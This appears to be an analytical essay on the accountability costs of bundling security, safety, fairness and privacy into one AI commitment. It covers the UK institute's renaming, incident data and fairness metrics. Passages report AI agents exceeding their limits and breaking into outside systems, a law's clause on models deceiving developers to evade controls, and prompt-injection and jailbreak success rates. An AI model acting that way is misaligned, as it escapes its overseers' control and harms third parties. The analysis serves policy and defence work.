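# Costs of bundling security, safety and ethics into a single AI obligation

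## What the four kinds of duty are and what accountability means

A voluntary AI code is a published set of commitments that companies choose to sign and that carries no penalty of its own. In July 2023 seven leading AI companies signed one with the US government, and eight more followed in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The commitments, set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), rest on three principles, "safety, security, and trust". These principles cover four kinds of duty: to resist attackers, to prevent accidental harm, to treat people fairly and to protect personal data.

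It is unclear what a company would have to show to prove it had kept such a promise. It could produce access records and a programme for catching disloyal staff to show that it protects its model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which are in practice the model itself). It would need test results for accidental harm, a comparison of how the model treats different groups of people for fairness, and an account of what personal data it holds and what the model can reveal for privacy. Someone competent to check the access records may be unable to interpret the comparison between groups. And if a company has protected its weights very well but done almost nothing about bias, a reader of the promise cannot tell whether the company has kept it, broken it or mostly kept it.

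Bundling several kinds of duty together is one possible reason for that difficulty. Others are vague wording and the lack of anyone with the power to enforce the duties. A code that dealt only with security could have both of those problems, so bundling accounts only for whatever difficulty remains after allowing for them.

### The four duties

Security means protecting a system, its data and its model weights from people or agents who deliberately attack or misuse it. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the US standards agency's guidance on managing AI risk, uses the usual engineering definition, in which a secure system maintains its confidentiality, integrity and availability. This means outsiders cannot read what they should not, tamper with the system, or shut it down.

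Safety means keeping the harm a system does to people and their surroundings within tolerable limits, whether or not anyone intends harm. The international standard ISO/IEC Guide 51, as described in *The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026), defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, so a safe system can still hurt someone occasionally. Risk here combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be.

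Many engineers distinguish safety from security by intent, with safety covering accidents and security covering attacks. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, give the example of a message that Alice sends to Bob. Noise on the line may garble it, so Alice attaches a checksum, a short number calculated from the message, and Bob repeats the calculation to check that he gets the same number. This detects errors caused by noise but not changes made by an eavesdropper, who can calculate a new checksum to match the rewritten message. To detect those changes, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key. In both cases she wants the message to arrive unaltered, but she needs a different tool for attacks than for accidents.

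Guide 51 also calls for designers to anticipate reasonably foreseeable misuse, so safety engineers have never dealt only with accidents. Defining safety by the harm therefore fits their practice better than separating it from security by intent. The harm definition separates the two less neatly, because an attacker who takes over a self-driving car and crashes it causes a failure of both.

Fairness means avoiding unjustified differences in how a system treats people or groups. A system can violate this duty even if nobody attacks it. NIST distinguishes systemic, statistical and human-cognitive sources of bias and points out that each can operate without discriminatory intent. Removing bias does not guarantee fairness either, since a system whose predictions are roughly even across demographic groups may still be unusable for people with disabilities. What counts as "unjustified" varies between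 cultures and uses, which makes fairness the hardest of the four duties to define.

Privacy means collecting, using and revealing personal data only in ways that the law and the people concerned allow. It overlaps with security when someone steals records. But a company can also violate privacy without any theft, by using data in a way nobody agreed to, and an AI system can infer things that a person never disclosed.

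Codes often list "ethics" alongside safety and security. Taken literally, the word would cover all four duties, since leaving a system open to criminals is also unethical. In practice it tends to mean whatever safety and security don't cover, which is mostly fairness and privacy. The White House placed both under "trust". Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* gives bias in AI decisions as its example of the ethical concerns that a narrow reading of safety might leave out. But Lin and colleagues classify bias under safety, and describe a medical system as "unsafe" because of it.

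### Four degrees of bundling

Duties can be bundled more or less tightly. In the loosest arrangement, they share one document. The White House commitments do this but number the pledges separately, so a reader can check the pledge on model weights without checking the one on privacy research.

Accountability is harder when duties share one clause. The same document has a single commitment to red-teaming (having people attack or provoke a system to find its faults) that covers both biological weapons and discrimination. A company that tested exhaustively for weapons risks but only superficially for discrimination could say, with some justification, that it had done its red-teaming.

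An assessor can also combine duties into one score. If the score is an average, good marks for security make up for bad marks for privacy, which is hard to reconcile with NIST's remark that trustworthiness is "only as strong as its weakest characteristics". Finally, a company can make one team responsible for several duties. *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024) reported that Google had recently moved 90% of an AI ethics group, its Responsible Innovation Team, into its Trust and Safety team. A single team gives outsiders one convenient place to complain, but it can also give up some of one duty for the sake of another without anyone outside finding out.

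The costs of these arrangements may well differ, and evidence about scores is of little use in judging documents. The arrangements may also have benefits. NIST warns that working on each characteristic separately will not make a system trustworthy, because the characteristics affect one another. For example, when data are sparse, techniques that protect privacy can make a model less accurate, which can affect fairness, so somebody has to consider both privacy and fairness.

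### Accountability

People use "accountability" for almost anything good about an institution. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens compared the word to a dustbin full of good intentions and proposed a narrower meaning, which has since become influential in research on algorithms. He defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, a court, an audit office or a journalist. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences.

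Scholars have disagreed about that last element, since some would count reporting and debate as enough. Bovens holds that the possibility of a consequence, even if nobody ever imposes one, distinguishes being held to account from merely providing information. The consequence can be a fine or public embarrassment, and it can come from someone other than the forum, as when an ombudsman exposes a failing and parliament then acts on it. Publishing information is therefore necessary for accountability but not sufficient, because publication alone does not make the actor answer to a particular forum.

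A voluntary code can pass this test, since Bovens allows the obligation to be informal or even self-imposed. But the White House commitments assign no body to question a signatory and judge its answers. The forum they mention is a place for companies to share standards. This gap is unrelated to bundling. Reporters and campaigners can partly fill it, since bad publicity counts as a consequence, but they need to know what a breach would look like, and bundling could plausibly make breaches harder to identify.

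Public bodies also face a problem that Bovens calls "many eyes", because they answer to several forums at once and each applies its own criteria. A company with four duties is in much the same position. A security auditor, a data protection authority and a court hearing a discrimination claim will want different evidence and may reach different conclusions about the same system.

The other is "many hands", a phrase the political theorist Dennis Thompson used of public officials in 1980. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computing, as one of four barriers to accountability. When many people contribute to an outcome, it is hard to say who is to blame, because the people closest to the harm often didn't make the decisions that led to it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, 2022) describes four levels at which this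 happens. Inside a company, no one person makes every development decision. Separate groups of engineers build separate parts. The finished software depends on other software, and all of it runs on hardware that can also fail.

Machine learning increases the number of people who may share responsibility for a harm. Bias can enter through the choice of a dataset and grow when developers later select among candidate models. A second company may then adapt the finished model to a use its makers never had in mind. If that use harms someone, the original developer may be partly to blame for failing to state what the model was for. Cooper and colleagues regard tracing such harms as a technical challenge that people can meet.

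A common way around the problem of many hands is to hold the organisation responsible as a whole and leave it to identify the culprits internally. Bovens calls this corporate accountability. It is a natural way to treat a company that has signed a code. The problem is therefore less of an obstacle to judging a signatory than it first appears, at least until a failure involves both a developer and a deployer (the firm that puts the model to use) and each blames the other.

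Bovens's definition raises three questions about any duty. An explanation has to be about something, so we need to know what the duty protects against. A judgment needs a standard, so we need to know how to decide whether the company has met the duty. A consequence has to fall on someone, so we need to know who must answer for a failure. Cooper and colleagues use a similar list, asking who is accountable, for what, to whom and under which circumstances. If the answers to all three questions were the same for security, safety, fairness and privacy, combining them in one promise would have few drawbacks. The more the answers differ, the more a single promise leaves unspecified.

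### How "AI safety" grew, and how Britain cut it back

The vocabulary was merging at about the time companies were signing these codes. Albergotti writes that for most of the decade before 2024, "AI safety" was an informal term used by a small group worried about catastrophe, while people who worked on algorithmic bias or surveillance saw themselves as working in different fields. Lin and colleagues recount that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an early and much-cited research agenda, concentrated on accidents and treated security as a related but separate subject.

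After products such as ChatGPT brought AI to every industry, people began to use "safety" for nearly everything that could go wrong. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said in 2023 that Britain's new AI Safety Institute would explore risks from "social harms like bias and misinformation" up to the most extreme. The American AI Safety Institute's mandate covered nuclear weapons, privacy and workforce skills. By 2025 the *International AI Safety Report*, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, counted malicious use as a safety matter too. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) points out that Chinese uses one word, *ānquán*, for both safety and security.

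Some people objected to the wider meaning. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warning about human extinction, told Albergotti that preventing extinction and making bank loans fair are different projects and should have different names. Albergotti added that the US agency for workplace safety protects workers from physical harm, and nobody asks it to police discrimination, retrain the unemployed and cut carbon emissions as well. There was also a worry that including bias would make the whole subject partisan and hinder work on bioweapons.

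Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, disputed the history. Nelson said that academic researchers and company trust and safety teams had always used a broad definition, and that the British institute was trying to narrow it. Both accounts may be accurate, since they describe different communities that used the same word.

Britain soon narrowed it further. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter to a parliamentary committee chair ten days later, Kyle (2025) said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech.

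Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, objected in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* that this left a whole range of harms unaddressed and that it was unclear whether any plan remained to deal with them. The AI Now Institute criticised the turn towards defence in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025), arguing that the frontier systems involved have cyber vulnerabilities that themselves threaten national security. The Center for AI Policy argued that an institute studying only misuse would be like an aviation regulator that worried about who was flying the plane and ignored whether the plane worked.

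The government argued that little had changed and that others were doing the remaining work. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, insisted that it had focused on security from the start, Fortune (2025) reported. In a written statement, *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) said that other parts of the department were addressing bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of remedies for discrimination, and through work on AI assurance. Kyle also said that risks might come from the models themselves, not only from people misusing them.

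The Center for AI Policy published its criticism on the day of the announcement, before Kyle's letter and statement appeared, and that last point largely answers it. Birtwistle's objection holds up better. Supporting remedies for bias is a different job from testing the most capable models for it, and Hogarth's account of the institute's past is hard to reconcile with what Sunak promised in 2023. Still, the argument for specialisation does not depend on that history. Weapons and cyber specialists may be the wrong people to judge whether a lending model is fair, and leaving that job to others is reasonable as long as somebody does it.

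The AI Security Institute still describes its goal as advanced AI that is "safe, secure and beneficial", although its remit has narrowed. It is a security research body with no legal power to make companies share their models (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*), and its change of name in 2025 did not give it that power. It can therefore examine only what companies choose to show it. In September 2026 the White House asked leading developers to keep new models from the institute until US agencies had reviewed them, and access resumed only after 17 days.

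## Who or what each field protects against

Security engineers plan for an opponent who wants to steal the model, corrupt its data or take it offline, and who will study the defences and try something else if the first attempt fails. Lin and colleagues describe a security problem in terms of an asset worth protecting, an adversary who wants to harm or exploit it, and a vulnerability that gives the adversary a way in. They count hackers, criminal organisations, people working for governments and malicious insiders among the adversaries.

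Safety engineers start from hazards, the conditions that can lead a system to cause harm, even if nobody intends the harm and the system doesn't malfunction. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, complained that AI developers had come to call a system safe when it did what its designers intended. In Khlaaf's example, a self-driving car instructed to move into the correct lane before a turn could follow that instruction perfectly and still cut in front of another driver. Its designers therefore need a separate safety requirement, such as a ban on crossing a lane boundary when this would make another road user brake, speed up or swerve sharply.

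Fairness usually involves no attacker. *When it comes to AI incidents*, a post on the AI policy website of the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy countries), gives the example of a facial recognition system that systematically fails to recognise people with certain features as human. Nobody has tampered with the system, and the people it harms did nothing more than walk past a camera. This looks like a safety problem, and Khlaaf counts biased output as a hazard, but bias is harder to notice than most hazards. A crash is obvious, but an unfair rejection of a job application can look the same as a fair one, and the unfairness may appear only when somebody compares how the system treats different groups.

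Privacy has to guard against both outsiders and the organisation that holds the data. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, describe outsiders who work out whether a particular person's record was in a model's training data, or who recover whole passages of that data from the finished model. They add that the company providing an AI service can also be the adversary, because it can read the logs of everything its users type. Its security team can use access controls to keep strangers out, but can't do much about the company itself, which decides who has access.

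Ethics guidelines tend to present security as something a company owes to the people its system affects, while companies have traditionally seen it as protecting their own assets. *What Is an AI Vulnerability, and Why Should We Care?* (Tuovinen and Halunen, 2024) draws this contrast and points out that the two interests usually, but not always, coincide. For example, someone who tricks a mass surveillance system to avoid identification is an attacker from the operator's point of view, but may be doing nothing wrong in terms of privacy.

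### Direction and intent

Khlaaf separates safety from security by the direction of the harm. Safety protects the surroundings from the system, and security protects the system from its surroundings. Lin and colleagues instead ask whether anyone intends the harm, as in the example of Alice's message. The two tests often agree, but not in these cases:

| | Someone intends the harm | Nobody intends the harm |
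|---|---|---|
| **The system suffers** | A thief copies the model weights. Both tests call this security. | An engineer leaves the weights on a public server by mistake. This is security by direction and safety by intent. |
| **People or surroundings suffer** | A swindler uses a voice-cloning tool, which works exactly as its maker designed it, to impersonate a victim's daughter. This is safety by direction and security by intent. | A chatbot gives a patient wrong medical advice. Both tests call this safety. |

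The disagreement over the swindler's case is more important, because such cases are common. The AI Incident Database, a public archive of reported harms, held 1,366 incidents by March 2026, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Of the 988 classified by intent, 416 were intentional, 560 were unintentional and 12 were neither. A separate classification by type of risk puts 283 incidents under malicious actors and misuse, and only 76 under privacy and security, the category that includes attacks on AI systems. A security department that went by intent might have to deal with around 400 of these incidents, while one that went by direction would have far fewer.

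These figures are rough. "Intentional" means that someone pursuing a goal expected the outcome, which would include a developer who made a system biased on purpose. Some attacks on systems may also be counted under the harm they caused, such as toxic content. A language model sorted the incidents, and Mylius (2025), who built the tool, warned in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* that it misclassifies some of them. However, MIT AI Risk Repository's *Incident Timeline* puts the tool's agreement with expert consensus at about the level of two independent experts. Occasional errors are unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 76 to 416.

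Qi and colleagues keep both tests and treat them as separate questions about the same system, which seems the best approach. An engineer choosing a defence needs to know whether an attacker will adapt to it, which is a matter of intent. A regulator or a victim will also want to know who was hurt, which intent doesn't show.

### Why an attacker changes the arithmetic

Suppose a model has a fault that appears in 1 of every 1,000 ordinary uses, and that the uses are independent. The chance that 1,000 uses all go well is 0.999^1,000, or about 0.37, so the chance of seeing the fault at least once is about 63%. For a fault rate p and n uses, the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

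A safety team can estimate how many customers will encounter a fault in a month and later check the estimate against complaints. If engineers halve the fault rate, they will roughly halve the number of people who encounter it.

Now suppose that a particular phrase in the input causes the fault, and that an attacker is looking for it. Someone trying ordinary inputs at random would have a 95% chance of finding the fault within about 3,000 attempts, which a script can make quickly. A skilled attacker would probably need fewer. Once the attacker finds the phrase, they can use it to trigger the fault every time. Halving the original fault rate would only make the random search take about twice as long.

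Attackers have less control over some faults. Many chatbots generate their words partly at random, so the same input may cause trouble one time and not the next. But an attacker can easily retry, and for either kind of fault, we can't infer how often an attacker could cause it from how often it occurs in ordinary use. Qi and colleagues make the same point with a more extreme example, a failure that would happen by accident once in a million times but that an attacker might exploit every time.

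Safety engineers usually try to minimise the average loss over the situations a system is likely to meet. Security engineers try to minimise the largest loss an adversary can cause, knowing that the adversary will choose an attack after seeing the defence. Game theorists call this a minimax problem. Past data are less useful for solving it because attackers change their methods.

A filter that a determined user can get round may still prevent a great deal of accidental harm, and Qi and colleagues think critics of such filters often overlook this. A company should therefore report how a filter performs in ordinary use separately from how it performs under attack.

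Some evidence suggests that a general duty to be safe doesn't reliably lead companies to think about attackers. The US Food and Drug Administration already had rules on managing the risks of medical devices, but in 2014 it had to issue guidance to make sure that manufacturers considered cybersecurity, and legislation followed in 2022. Qi and colleagues found a similar imbalance in AI developers' technical reports. One of Meta's 2023 reports on its Llama models contained the word "safety" 299 times and "security" five times. A word count is a crude measure, since a developer can discuss attacks under the heading of safety. But all five mentions of security were general remarks, and Qi and colleagues judged that such reports seldom examined vulnerability to attack systematically.

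The White House commitments promised "red-teaming" for several kinds of risk at once, but the term has two meanings. In cybersecurity, Khlaaf explains, a red team stages an attack to find out whether an organisation can detect it and respond. AI developers use the term for provoking a model into harmful output and then updating the model, which Khlaaf considers closer to stress testing, a safety technique. A company could do a lot of this kind of testing without learning whether it would notice a real intruder.

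### Cases that fit no single field

A legitimate user who asks a chatbot for help with a fraud is difficult to classify, because they haven't broken into anything. Lin and colleagues classify misuse under security when someone deliberately exploits a weakness, for example by tricking a model into ignoring its safety filters. They classify it under safety when the harm comes from the model's own shortcomings and nobody is hostile.

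Tuovinen and Halunen doubt that a bypassed filter is necessarily a vulnerability. Malicious use can also be seen as inherent in a general-purpose tool, and the filters as arbitrary limits on what it does. Qi and colleagues take nearly the opposite view. They treat a filter as a critical property of the system, so they count breaking it as a security failure even if the answer the attacker gets is useless.

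Their view suggests that if the user had to defeat a safeguard, the company has a security failure to explain. If the model simply complied, the security team may have done nothing wrong, but the company has to explain why it released a product that helps with fraud. The victim suffers the same loss in both cases, so safety is involved either way.

Data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the data a model learns from, can combine a security failure with unfairness. Tuovinen and Halunen point out that an attacker could use it to bias a system's decisions. The OECD.AI post lists a possible example of similar manipulation, in which a hate campaign allegedly caused Google to show antisemitic images to people searching for Jewish baby strollers. People are treated just as unfairly when an outsider causes the bias, but the remedy is different. Collecting more representative data won't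 stop an attacker who can still tamper with it, and a fairness specialist might measure the bias accurately without discovering that someone introduced it deliberately.

AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision, complicate the distinction between security and safety. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) mentions recent incidents in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents exceeded their intended limits and gained unauthorised access to outside systems, including the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This was a security incident for Hugging Face because an intruder got in, but closer to a safety failure for OpenAI because its own system had harmed someone else. Khlaaf's test supports both classifications, depending on which company's system it is applied to.

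The test of intent is harder to apply to AI agents. The adversaries that Lin and colleagues list are all people or organisations, and it is unclear whether an agent pursuing a goal can be malicious in the same sense. Defenders can largely ignore this question, because an agent that tries one way in after another adapts as a human attacker would. They have to plan for the worst it could do rather than for its average behaviour.

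### What an incident report has to record

These differences affect what an incident report needs to record. The OECD.AI post argues that the OECD's common framework for reporting AI incidents lacks information that security specialists need. The post compares the camera that fails to recognise some people as human with a second case, in which people change their appearance so that a home security camera won't detect them. The framework didn't cover how easily people can do this, how many know the trick, or which other products contain the same components, all of which investigators need to find out to prevent a repeat of the second case.

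Adding all the security questions to every report would cause the opposite problem. A person injured by a malfunctioning robot has no attacker to describe, and according to the post, requiring detailed attack documentation can obscure what matters in such a case.

The two kinds of report may also need different handling once filed. Security teams often keep a little-known weakness secret until they have repaired it, since publicity would help attackers. That reason rarely applies to a discriminatory hiring tool, where secrecy mainly makes it harder for rejected applicants to learn that they have grounds for complaint.

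Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2024), in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, developed a report form specifically for attacks on AI systems, after asking twelve specialists what they would want to know. The standards body ETSI later chose it as the basis for a standard. It covers the harm, as a general form would, but also:

- who had access to the model, its inputs and its data
- which defences were in place, and whether and how someone got round them
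- whether there is evidence that someone caused the incident on purpose
- whether other AI systems might have the same weakness

General forms have a different focus, and they vary in what they cover. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), the OECD framework covers how people were using the system, how autonomous it was and which groups it affected, such as children or trade unions. The European Commission's draft template focuses on harm to users. This could be a serious gap for fairness, because the user of a hiring system is the employer, not the applicant it treats unfairly.

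A law's wording can have a similar effect. California's SB 53 uses a single term, "critical safety incident", for several kinds of event that developers must report. Unauthorised access to a model's weights counts only if it results in death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get round the developer's controls counts if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk, even if nobody has been harmed. A theft of weights that hurts no one would not count under the clause on weights, although it is a clear security failure. New York has adopted the same definition.

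The OECD.AI post proposes either leaving security incidents out of the common framework or adding security fields that reporters fill in only when they are relevant. The second option is more practical because reporters often don't know yet whether there was an attacker, and it lets them report everything in one place. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) had already proposed a disclosure process for AI that went beyond security vulnerabilities. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, from the MIT AI Risk Repository, describes FLARE-AI, a reporting tool that puts this idea into practice and that 49 experts from 32 organisations helped to develop. But extra fields have drawbacks. Early readers of the form by Bieringer and colleagues found it bureaucratic, and it called for some information that reporters didn't know or that companies would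 rather not share.

### Whether the categories overlap too much to separate

Some people may object that the categories overlap too much to sort usefully. This problem is older than modern AI. *The SEMA referential framework* (Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet, 2010) compared how the electricity grid, nuclear power and telecommunications sectors used "safety" and "security", and found inconsistencies and overlaps.

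Experts also disagree about individual cases. Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter, began to produce hate speech in 2016 after users provoked it. Tuovinen and Halunen treat this as a clear case of deliberate exploitation. Qi and colleagues use it to illustrate the grey area between attack and ordinary use, since casual users sometimes provoke a system out of curiosity or for fun.

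In November 2023, Tuovinen and Halunen searched six databases for real incidents in which someone deliberately exploited a weakness in an AI component and caused demonstrable harm. Six incidents clearly qualified, 27 partly did and eight might have. The search was difficult partly because people define "AI vulnerability" so vaguely. One vulnerability database even included ChatGPT's failure to follow instructions about which words to use.

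Other evidence suggests that intentional and unintentional incidents can usually be separated. Only 12 of the 988 incidents in the AI Incident Database, about 1%, fell outside these two groups. The true share of doubtful cases is probably higher, because a language model that has to choose a label may do so on thin evidence. When Bieringer and colleagues had three people fill in their form for the same five incidents, the coders had on average 71% of all tags in common. This is encouraging, but five incidents are very few, and the coders had helped to design the form. The exercise also tested whether people describe a security incident in the same way, not whether they can distinguish one from an accident.

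In a larger trial, *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* (2026) used three language models to sort 6,639 incidents into 20 categories, with "out of scope" as an alternative for real harms that aren't vulnerabilities in a language model, such as a biased hiring tool. The models classified some incidents differently. The counts were also less reliable for social harms than for security, partly because the reports of discrimination and deepfakes read like news stories. Pooling the two kinds of report is therefore likely to yield better information about attacks than about discrimination.

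The objection is therefore a good one against any system that puts each incident in exactly one category. It is much weaker against asking about every incident both whether someone attacked the system and who was harmed. Sidhu and colleagues make a similar distinction, arguing that several classifications can coexist because each answers a different question, but that legal definitions need to agree because they determine what companies have to do. A lender whose model discriminates because of poisoned data has both a security failure and a fairness failure to explain.

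## What counts as success in each field

Each of the four fields has its own tests for whether someone has met a duty. The tests differ in what they measure, who sets the pass mark, and when the work may stop.

### Safety: a risk that society tolerates

Whether a product is safe under ISO/IEC Guide 51 depends on what counts as harm and how much risk is tolerable. The guide, *Safety aspects* (2014), defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A risk is tolerable if people accept it in a given context "based on the current values of society".

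Designers assess and reduce risk in repeated rounds. They identify the likely users, the intended use and the foreseeable misuse, then list the hazards and estimate the risk from each. If a risk is too high, they reduce it and estimate again. They may stop once every remaining risk is tolerable, although ISO/IEC call for a review of the tolerable level of risk when new technology makes further improvement affordable.

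Physical danger can be measured as a yearly probability of death. Billarand (2022) reproduces a scale from the 1980s by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which treats a risk below 1 in a million as negligible. A risk above about 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable for the public in all but exceptional circumstances, and the limit for workers is about 1 in 1,000.

Engineers can turn such limits into targets for individual parts. Khlaaf describes safety integrity levels, which specify how often a protective function may fail when needed. If a plant's emergency shutdown is needed ten times a year and fails one time in 1,000, it will fail once a century on average.

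AI developers can rarely produce figures like these. Machine learning models fail in new and unpredictable ways, so Khlaaf thinks it is hard even to decide what risk to tolerate. A general-purpose model also has too many uses to assess at once. Khlaaf recommends assessing one defined setting at a time, much as aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design rather than vehicles in general.

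Developers of the most capable models often describe risk in words. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the company had assessed an earlier model, Fable 5, as posing "very low alignment risk", meaning risk from a model acting against its developers' intentions. It also reports that Opus 5 showed no new concerning properties of this kind. These assessments may well be right, but a reader can't place "very low" on a scale like the Health and Safety Executive's.

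ISO/IEC Guide 51 also discourages the word "safe" where it adds no information, because people may take it as a guarantee against all risk. It recommends "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet", for example. By the same reasoning, a company that promises "safe AI" should name the harm it means to prevent. The guide's definition of harm also leaves out unfair job rejections, which don't injure anyone's health or damage property, so a company could meet Guide 51 in full and still discriminate.

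### Security: resistance to a stated attacker

No system can resist every attacker, so a security test has to start by describing the attacker: what they want, what access they have and how many times they may try. Testers of AI systems commonly report an attack success rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that the name is misleading, because the figure is usually the share of the attacker's goals that testers achieved, not the share of attacks that worked. Some testers count a goal as achieved if any one of hundreds of attempts succeeds. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts.

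That number comes from a real comparison, in which researchers allowed their own method 392 responses per goal and a rival method only one, and reported success rates of 89% and 31% respectively. To find out how much repetition alone can achieve, Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 supposedly harmful requests, undisguised, to one of Meta's Llama 2 models. An earlier study had reported that 31% of these requests succeeded when sent once. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent each request 50 times, at a setting that makes the answers more random, 83% succeeded at least once. The best of 17 specialised techniques in the earlier study had reached 88%, although that study used a different judge of success.

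The judge, which is often another AI model, can distort the result. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two systems that each comply with harmful requests half the time. A judge that is right about 80% of their answers could still score one at 46% and the other at 60%, because it makes different kinds of mistakes about each. The requests may also be poorly chosen. The 160 "harmful" ones included a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully, which a model can answer without breaking any sensible policy.

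Developers have begun to publish more informative figures for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that an AI agent will read. In a test by the security firm Gray Swan, a strong attack got through Claude Opus 4.5's defences 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance, about 99% of attackers would have succeeded by the hundredth. The observed 63% suggests that attacks on some targets succeed within a few attempts, while attacks on others almost always fail. Testers therefore have to measure success over repeated attempts, because they can't calculate it from the single-attempt rate.

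An attack's success rate depends on the setting as well as the number of attempts. VentureBeat reported that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed all 200 times in a restricted coding environment. When the model was operating a graphical interface, the same kind of attack succeeded 17.8% of the time at the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. Extra safeguards lowered the latter figure to 57.1%.

These defences have improved quickly. According to The Decoder, Anthropic reported no successful attacks on browser agents in 129 scenarios for Opus 5, released in July 2026. On a Gray Swan test, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for the previous version. But even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, a true success rate of about 2% could still have produced no successes. Real attackers will also look for scenarios that the testers left out.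 OpenAI said in December 2025 that developers might never fully solve prompt injection. A company can decide that a rate is low enough to release a product, but it has to test again when attackers find new methods.

### Fairness: a comparison between groups

In American employment law, the best-known numerical test is the four-fifths rule. Under guidelines from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and other federal agencies (EEOC, 1978), officials compare each group's selection rate with that of the group selected most often, and generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. If an employer selects 30% of the applicants in one group and 20% in another, the ratio is 20/30, or 0.67, which is below the threshold.

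The ratio is a rule of thumb, and the guidelines allow exceptions in both directions. With ten applicants in each group, selection rates of 30% and 20% mean three people selected against two, which could easily be chance. With 1,000 in each group, the same rates are very unlikely to be due to chance. Conversely, an employer that selects 90% of one group and 80% of another passes with a ratio of 0.89, although it rejects people in the second group twice as often. Officials may still find adverse impact if the difference is both statistically and practically significant.

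An employer whose selection procedure falls short can still defend it by validating it, for example by showing that test scores predict job performance. But if an equally valid procedure with less adverse impact is available, the employer should use that one. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the commission, describes the underlying question in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) as whether a screening device measures what the job requires. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) explained how the law on adverse impact may apply to AI hiring tools.

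The 0.8 threshold may not last. In July 2026 the commission announced plans to rescind the 1978 guidelines, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC Identifies Broad Rulemaking Initiative Targeting Reporting Requirements* (2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. The commission cannot abolish liability for adverse impact, because Congress wrote it into the Civil Rights Act. Employers could therefore remain liable without the threshold that officials have used to judge whether they comply.

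Selection rates are only one way to compare groups, and other reasonable measures can conflict with them and with each other. Suppose a tool screens 100 applicants from each of two groups, and 50 applicants in group A can do the job but only 20 in group B can.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants the tool selects | 50 | 20 |
| Selected applicants who can do the job | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
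| Capable applicants the tool rejects | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Unsuitable applicants the tool selects | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |

The tool is fair by two measures, since selected applicants are equally likely to be capable whichever group they come from, and capable applicants are equally likely to be rejected. But an applicant who isn't capable is four times as likely to be selected from group A as from group B. The tool also selects 50% of applicants from group A and 20% from group B, a ratio of 0.4, which is far below the four-fifths threshold.

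Better engineering won't usually remove the conflict. Let p be the share of a group who can do the job, v the share of selected applicants who can do it, m the share of capable applicants the tool rejects, and f the share of unsuitable applicants it selects. Then:

f = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

If v and m are the same for both groups but p differs, f must also differ, unless the tool selects no unsuitable applicants or rejects every capable one. Alexandra Chouldechova, who later led the work on attack success rates, published this relation in 2017. Other researchers proved a similar result around the same time.

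Someone therefore has to choose which measure counts. A capable person whom the tool rejects will care most about m, and an employer will care most about v. p may also be wrong if "can do the job" means a good rating from biased managers. Bundling doesn't cause this difficulty, since a code about fairness alone would have it too unless it specified the measure.

### Privacy: permission and disclosure

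Privacy specialists ask both whether a company was allowed to use someone's data and how much the result could reveal about that person, and they have to answer each question separately.

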